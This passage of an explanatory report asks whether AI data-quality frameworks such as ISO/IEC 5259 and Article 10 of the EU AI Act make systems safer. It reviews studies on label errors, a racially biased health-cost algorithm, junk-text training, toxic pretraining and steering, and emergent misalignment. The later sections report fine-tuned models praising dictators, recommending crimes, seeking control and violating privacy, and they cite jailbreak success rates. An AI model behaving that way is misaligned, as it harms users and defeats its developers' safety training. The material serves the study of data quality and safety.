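| 25% | 0.826 | 0.750 | 0.462 | 0.987 |
| 50% | 0.776 | 0.500 | 0.340 | 0.975 |

The quality scores and the model's performance fell together, which is encouraging but not very surprising, since the same error rate drove both. The absolute scores are more informative. The model performed best on data with a value completeness of only 0.583, which a hospital that required 0.95 would have rejected. Syntactic accuracy was still 0.975 when half of the cells were wrong, because it ignores missing values and is averaged over many columns, most of which had only missing values. A manager who saw only that score would probably approve the data.

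A more serious limitation concerns training data, because Jung and colleagues always trained the model on the clean parts of the dataset and planted errors only in the part used for testing. The experiment therefore measures how a model trained on clean data handles bad inputs. It doesn't show what happens when a model learns from bad records.

They acknowledge two main limitations. A measure that learns from reference data accepts wrong values that appear in that data and rejects valid ones that do not. Planted errors may also differ from those that occur in practice. The first limitation would affect the hospital badly if it used its own old records as the reference, because those records have the same shortage of minority patients.

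### Article 10 of the EU's AI Act

ISO/IEC 5259 is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act makes data quality a legal duty for providers of high-risk AI systems. These include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or credit, or assists in robotic surgery, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Under Article 10, training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. Providers must also look for possible biases and take steps to prevent and reduce them.

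These terms correspond roughly to characteristics in Part 2, so it is possible to set them beside the classes that Jung and colleagues use.

| Article 10 | Closest measures in Part 2 | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Feature relevance, record relevance | A reference |
| Sufficiently representative | Representativeness ratio | Human judgement |
| Free of errors | Syntactic accuracy, semantic accuracy | A reference |
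| Complete | Completeness of values, records and labels | Mostly just the data |

The match is loose. Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026) observe in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* that engineers usually take completeness to mean that the records have no gaps, while under the Act it also means covering the relevant population. A table with no empty cells but no minority patients is complete only in the engineers' sense. The researchers also note a tension with EU data protection law, which limits the use of personal data to what is necessary. A hospital may need to record ethnicity to check whether its data are representative, but Article 10 allows such sensitive data to be used to detect and correct bias only in exceptional cases.

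Article 10 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives two new dates. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I apply from 2 August 2028. If the hospital's model counts as a medical device, the later date probably applies.

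Late standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard, one whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. As of October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and the European Parliament research service described the rest as still under development.

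CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on datasets, prEN 18284 (*Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*), is meant to provide metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, which closely follow the wording of Article 10 of the EU AI Act. Work began in September 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. A June 2025 outline by Davenport, who convenes the working group, appears in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. It has separate chapters on raw data and on annotations, such as labels, and refers readers to other standards for poisoning and bias. Davenport asked for help standardising the Act's vaguer terms, such as "strictly necessary".

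CEN and CENELEC have adopted Part 2 of ISO/IEC 5259 as a European standard, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces it without modification. But it is not a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act, so a provider that calculates every score in Part 2 still has to show by other means that its data satisfy Article 10. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) argue that few practical guides yet exist for turning the Act's requirements into checks. They offer their own list of checks, which combines controls on an organisation's processes with tests of its data and models.

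### What practitioners do now

In a survey that began in November 2024, Wang and colleagues questioned 185 people in 24 EU countries who work on machine-learning products. Two-thirds said they fill in missing values, the most common data-quality activity in the survey, and half said they verify that data are accurate. The most common problems were missing values (43%), poor documentation (41%), privacy (37%), incorrect values (33%) and bias (30%). Asked why they deal with data problems, 68% mentioned the effect on model performance.

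The common practice of filling gaps in data can make the completeness measures misleading. If the hospital replaces each missing blood pressure with the average, value completeness for that column rises to 1, although nobody has measured another patient. The emergency patients, whose readings are most often missing, would then appear to have ordinary blood pressure. A hospital would do better to measure completeness before filling the gaps and to record which values are estimates.

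People who worked on fair representation were also more likely to report biased data as an unsolved problem (a correlation of about 0.58). Teams probably do more of this work where bias is worse or easier to see, so Wang and colleagues are right not to conclude that it is useless. People who worked with legal teams knew of 3.8 regulatory aspects of handling personal data on average, compared with 1.9 for the others. Lawyers may be teaching them, or companies in regulated industries may have both more lawyers and better-informed engineers. The researchers found participants through their own contacts and online communities, and 30% worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees, so smaller firms may well be doing less.

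For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026), the same research group interviewed 14 practitioners between April and December 2025. None of their organisations had unified tools for evaluating bias that would meet Article 10, and they typically relied on improvised scripts. One data scientist at a bank spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report, and used the title's phrase to describe having to reconstruct why a model included certain fields. The sample is small, and the researchers could not check the accounts against the companies' systems.

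Many of the problems were about who knew or did what, and had little to do with formulas. Engineers who collected the data did not always know what mattered for the model, and model builders were sometimes unsure who had checked the data. One participant said that the technical team had expected the legal team to review its procedures, while the legal team thought the technical team was controlling those procedures itself. Part 5 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2025), has a clause on "ambiguous responsibilities for data" and advises boards to establish clear roles for handling data throughout its life. An organisation like that one would probably do better to start with Part 5 than with the measures in Part 2.

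## Does data that passes these checks make a system safer?

The frameworks assume that better data lead to safer AI. The Japan AI Safety Institute calls data quality "the first and most essential step in securing trustworthy AI". To test this assumption, researchers have to change a model's training data, or the labels used to evaluate it, and then observe how the system behaves. Jung and colleagues left the training data clean, so their experiment cannot show whether the assumption is true. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) warned that the link between data characteristics and a system's compliance with its requirements is "notoriously complex and difficult to establish".

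Five studies give some idea of the link between passing these checks and system safety. They were done for other purposes, and two are older than ISO/IEC 5259, so applying them to the frameworks takes some interpretation.

### Wrong labels in test data

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten popular datasets of images, text and audio in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. A program flagged examples whose labels disagreed with a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers checked each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

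Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in the datasets they studied. The rate ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of doodles. It was 5.8% in ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs. But when experts checked a sample of ImageNet photographs that the program had not flagged, they found problems with 16% of the labels, and the researchers concluded that the true error rate was closer to 20%. A developer who required 90% of labels to be correct would accept ImageNet based on the first estimate but reject it based on the second.

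The researchers also compared 34 image-recognition models. Correcting ImageNet's labels hardly changed the overall ranking, but it changed the ranking a lot on the 1,428 photographs for which the workers had agreed on a different label. On those photographs, NASNet, a large model, fell from 1st to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from 34th to 1st. One explanation is that the larger models had learned to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes.

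The method probably exaggerates the reversal. Northcutt and colleagues used a ResNet-50 model to find the suspect ImageNet labels and suggest replacements, which favours models that make similar predictions. Still, the mechanism is plausible and would matter in a hospital. If radiologists tend to label scans with very small tumours as clear, a large model could learn the same habit. It would then score higher against the radiologists' test labels than a smaller model that finds more of the tumours. Random mistakes would do less damage, because a model cannot learn to predict them.

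The error rate also matters. In ImageNet, about 2.9% of the usable labels were wrong and had a clear correction. If that share had been 9%, ResNet-18 would have outperformed ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, but ResNet-50 would still have scored higher on the original ones. This supports the frameworks' concern with accuracy, at least for test data, although the experiment measured image recognition, not safety.

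### A correct label for the wrong thing

American health systems use algorithms to choose patients for extra help with complex medical needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 article in *Science* by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a widely used one that scored each patient's risk by predicting the cost of their future care. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

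The cost records were accurate, but cost was a biased substitute for illness. Because of unequal access to care, health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The algorithm was also good at predicting costs, the task its developers had set, and according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, it did so equally well for both groups. Separate error rates for each group would therefore not have revealed the bias, although they could expose the fault at the hospital's inner-city clinic.

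When the researchers changed the label to include the number of chronic illnesses a patient would probably have in the next year, the bias fell by 84%, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. This is strong evidence that a decision about data can deprive people of care. The figures show who would get help, but not how many people became sicker without it.

### Training on social media posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether junk text harms language models that have already finished their main training. They took posts from Twitter/X and defined junk in two ways:

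- By engagement, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement at all.
- By content, another language model sorted posts into high-quality ones and junk, such as clickbait and conspiracy theories. It agreed with three graduate students 76% of the time.

Four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters were then trained on either junk or control posts. The engagement version used about 1.2 million tokens of each. Every model then received the same brief instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. The first two tests cover science questions and finding information in long texts, and higher scores are better. The last two measure how readily the model follows harmful instructions, so lower scores are better.

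| Test | No posts | Long, ignored posts | Short, popular posts | High-quality posts | Junk by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| RULER | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| AdvBench risk | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| HH-RLHF risk | 57.2 | 63.4 | 70.8 | 61.8 | 70.2 |

Junk clearly damaged the model's abilities, and most of its mistakes on science questions came from skipping some or all of the reasoning. The safety results are weaker evidence for data checks. High-quality posts raised the AdvBench risk from 61.4 to 83.8, almost as much as junk, which raised it to 84.4. The better posts had a clearer advantage on HH-RLHF, but they still left the model less safe than it had been with no posts. Xing and colleagues cite earlier research in which even benign fine-tuning, or further training on a small dataset, weakened a model's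 safety training. A developer who checked the quality of the posts but did not retest the model would miss the drop in safety.

The amount of junk mattered, but risk did not rise in proportion to it. AdvBench risk was 68.6 with 20% short, popular posts in the mix, almost the same as with none, and 89.0 with 50%. A developer who tried a small amount first could easily conclude that the posts were harmless.

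The researchers also tested the effects of length and popularity separately. Training on short posts instead of long ones raised AdvBench risk by 28.6 points, while training on popular posts instead of ignored ones raised it by only 6.4. On science questions, training on popular posts harmed performance more than training on short ones. None of the 23 characteristics in ISO/IEC 5259-2 corresponds to popularity, and a short, popular post can be accurate, complete and grammatical.

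The damage was hard to repair. Even after the researchers increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 examples to 50,000, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, gaps of about 17 points remained on both ARC-Challenge and AdvBench. This is a good reason to check data before training, as the frameworks recommend. But the study covers one platform and four fairly small models, and the largest effects came from training on only junk posts, which few developers would do.

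### Toxic text that made a model easier to control

The Japanese guide includes a question about whether data are free of offensive language. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can end up more offensive after training and adjustment if developers remove such text from its training data.

The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, from scratch. They used the same amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages, for each version, but varied the share of training data that came from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content, from 0% to 25%. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance, then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

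One method was steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. The researchers first find a direction in the activations that distinguishes toxic from harmless text, and then push the activations away from toxicity. This works badly if the direction overlaps with directions for other things, because the push disturbs those too. Li and colleagues define the "entanglement" of feature i as

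max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means no overlap, and a value of 1 means that two features share a direction. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, some overlap was unavoidable. When one feature was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high, and adding more examples reduced it. The researchers therefore expected that a model with more experience of toxic text would represent toxicity more distinctly and be easier to steer.

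The results for Olmo-1B fit this explanation. The table compares the model trained without 4chan posts with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan posts. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. Loss is the error in predicting ordinary web text, so a rise means the model has lost some general ability.

| Method | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
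| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model when none of these methods was used, but less toxic when any one of them was. Weak steering cut toxicity by two-thirds with little loss of ability. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity but did more damage to the model. Steered models became more toxic again when the share of 4chan data rose above 10%.

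Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts designed to produce harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% of the time on the one trained with 4chan data.

The experiment does not justify adding toxic text to every model. It used a small model and one kind of bad data, and the version trained with 4chan data was more toxic without further training or steering. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports the idea that models can benefit from some negative examples, but recommends filtering out especially harmful ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) favours filtering out knowledge that could help people do serious harm, arguing that safeguards added after training are not robust enough. Developers still filter training data.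 The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data before training, and then training the model further for safety.

### Insecure code and unrelated harm

In 2025 Betley and colleagues described an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, in which the requests did not call for security flaws (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026). Afterwards the models sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming.

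In the comparison groups, secure code did not have this effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that nearly identical insecure code mostly did not have it either when the researchers presented the code as material for a security course. The same flaws in the code could therefore have very different effects depending on why the assistant appeared to be writing them.

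Other kinds of narrow training can do the same. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The type of data also affects the type of harm. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to give harmful recommendations.

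The model matters too, since a dataset that is dangerous for one may do little to another. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues found the strongest effects in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Within the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code has produced the effect only in versions specialised for programming, according to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026).

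The training method also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions inside the model, present before fine-tuning, that underlie the broad misbehaviour. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. Some emphasise a hidden "persona", others the intent that the data imply, and others the training process.

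### Which checks would have flagged the data?

The health-care and insecure-code studies did not apply the three frameworks to their data, so the verdicts below are an interpretation of the frameworks' wording and the measures Jung and colleagues list.

| Check | Health-care costs | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259: label completeness | Passes | Passes |
| ISO/IEC 5259: semantic accuracy | Passes, because the costs are correct | Depends on whether "accurate" code must be secure |
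| ISO/IEC 5259: label effectiveness | Perhaps flags, depending on the expert | Perhaps flags, depending on the expert |
| Japanese guide: bias | Perhaps flags | Passes |
| Japanese guide: malicious or malfunctioning programs | Does not apply | Probably flags |
| AVID: P0104 | Does not fit | Fits loosely |

The health-care costs would probably have passed these checks. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable, well-measured quantity. Label effectiveness seems the most promising ISO measure, but it relies on an expert's judgement and would catch the problem only if the expert doubted that cost reflects need. The ISO relevance measures apply to features and records, not labels.

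The Japanese guide is mainly for language models, but its question about racial bias could help here. An evaluator who only compared costs by race might see little wrong, because sicker Black patients could cost about as much as healthier White ones. It would be more useful to compare patients who are equally ill. AVID's code P0104 does not fit, because the costs were neither missing nor inaccurate. Its code for proxy features, P0103, is closer, although the proxy here was the label rather than a feature.

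*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a more direct question: "Is the prediction target an appropriate proxy for patient health care outcomes or needs?" Software can help answer it, but someone still has to suspect that the original label is a poor proxy and suggest alternatives. AEquity, a tool presented in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible labels, using data from 1,024 patients.

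The Japanese guide does better at catching the insecure code. Most evaluators would probably flag 6,000 programs with security flaws, even though such a program may be neither malicious nor malfunctioning, since it can run normally and its author may mean no harm. The guide's question about information useful for cyber-attacks gives evaluators another reason to flag them.

They would have the same reasons to flag the security-course version, which was largely harmless. An ISO accuracy score that counted secure programs would be about the same for both versions. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to read the requests along with the code. Even an evaluator who rejected the right dataset would probably have expected the model to write insecure programs rather than praise dictators. P0104 would be little help because it covers features, and the insecure code is the output the model learns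 to produce. If an attacker had supplied the examples, data poisoning would be a better description.

### How far the frameworks can answer this evidence

Supporters of the frameworks could fairly reply that nobody promised good data would be enough. The statement of purpose in AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC FDIS 5259-2* (2024) describes data quality as "necessary" for safe and reliable systems, which is a weaker claim than calling it sufficient. AVID's taxonomy classifies failures and does not certify data. The reply accounts for the high-quality posts that made Llama 3 less safe, because a system can meet a necessary condition and still fail for another reason.

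The 4chan experiment is harder to answer, because data that failed a check produced a less toxic model after steering. Supporters of the checks could appeal to the ISO definition that Reis and colleagues quote, which ties data quality to an organisation's requirements. Under that definition, data containing 10% toxic text may be good if the developer plans to steer the model. That is consistent, but the developer could find this out only by training and testing several models. If data counts as good whenever the final system turns out well, developers can't use the definition to choose data beforehand.

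Defining quality by intended use works better for the health-care algorithm. If the requirements had specified a label that reflected illness equally well for Black and White patients, cost would have failed as a label. But the organisation writes its own requirements, and the data would have passed if it had asked only for accurate cost records.

Continued testing is the most convincing part of the reply. The Japan AI Safety Institute tells evaluators to examine the training data first, then the model, and finally the whole system, including while people are using it. Its guide also covers toxic output, so evaluators who followed all of it would have a good chance of catching the model trained on insecure code, provided they asked about more than programming. Testing would have helped with the health-care algorithm only if somebody had measured illness, because monthly checks of the cost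 predictions could have found them equally accurate for Black and White patients.
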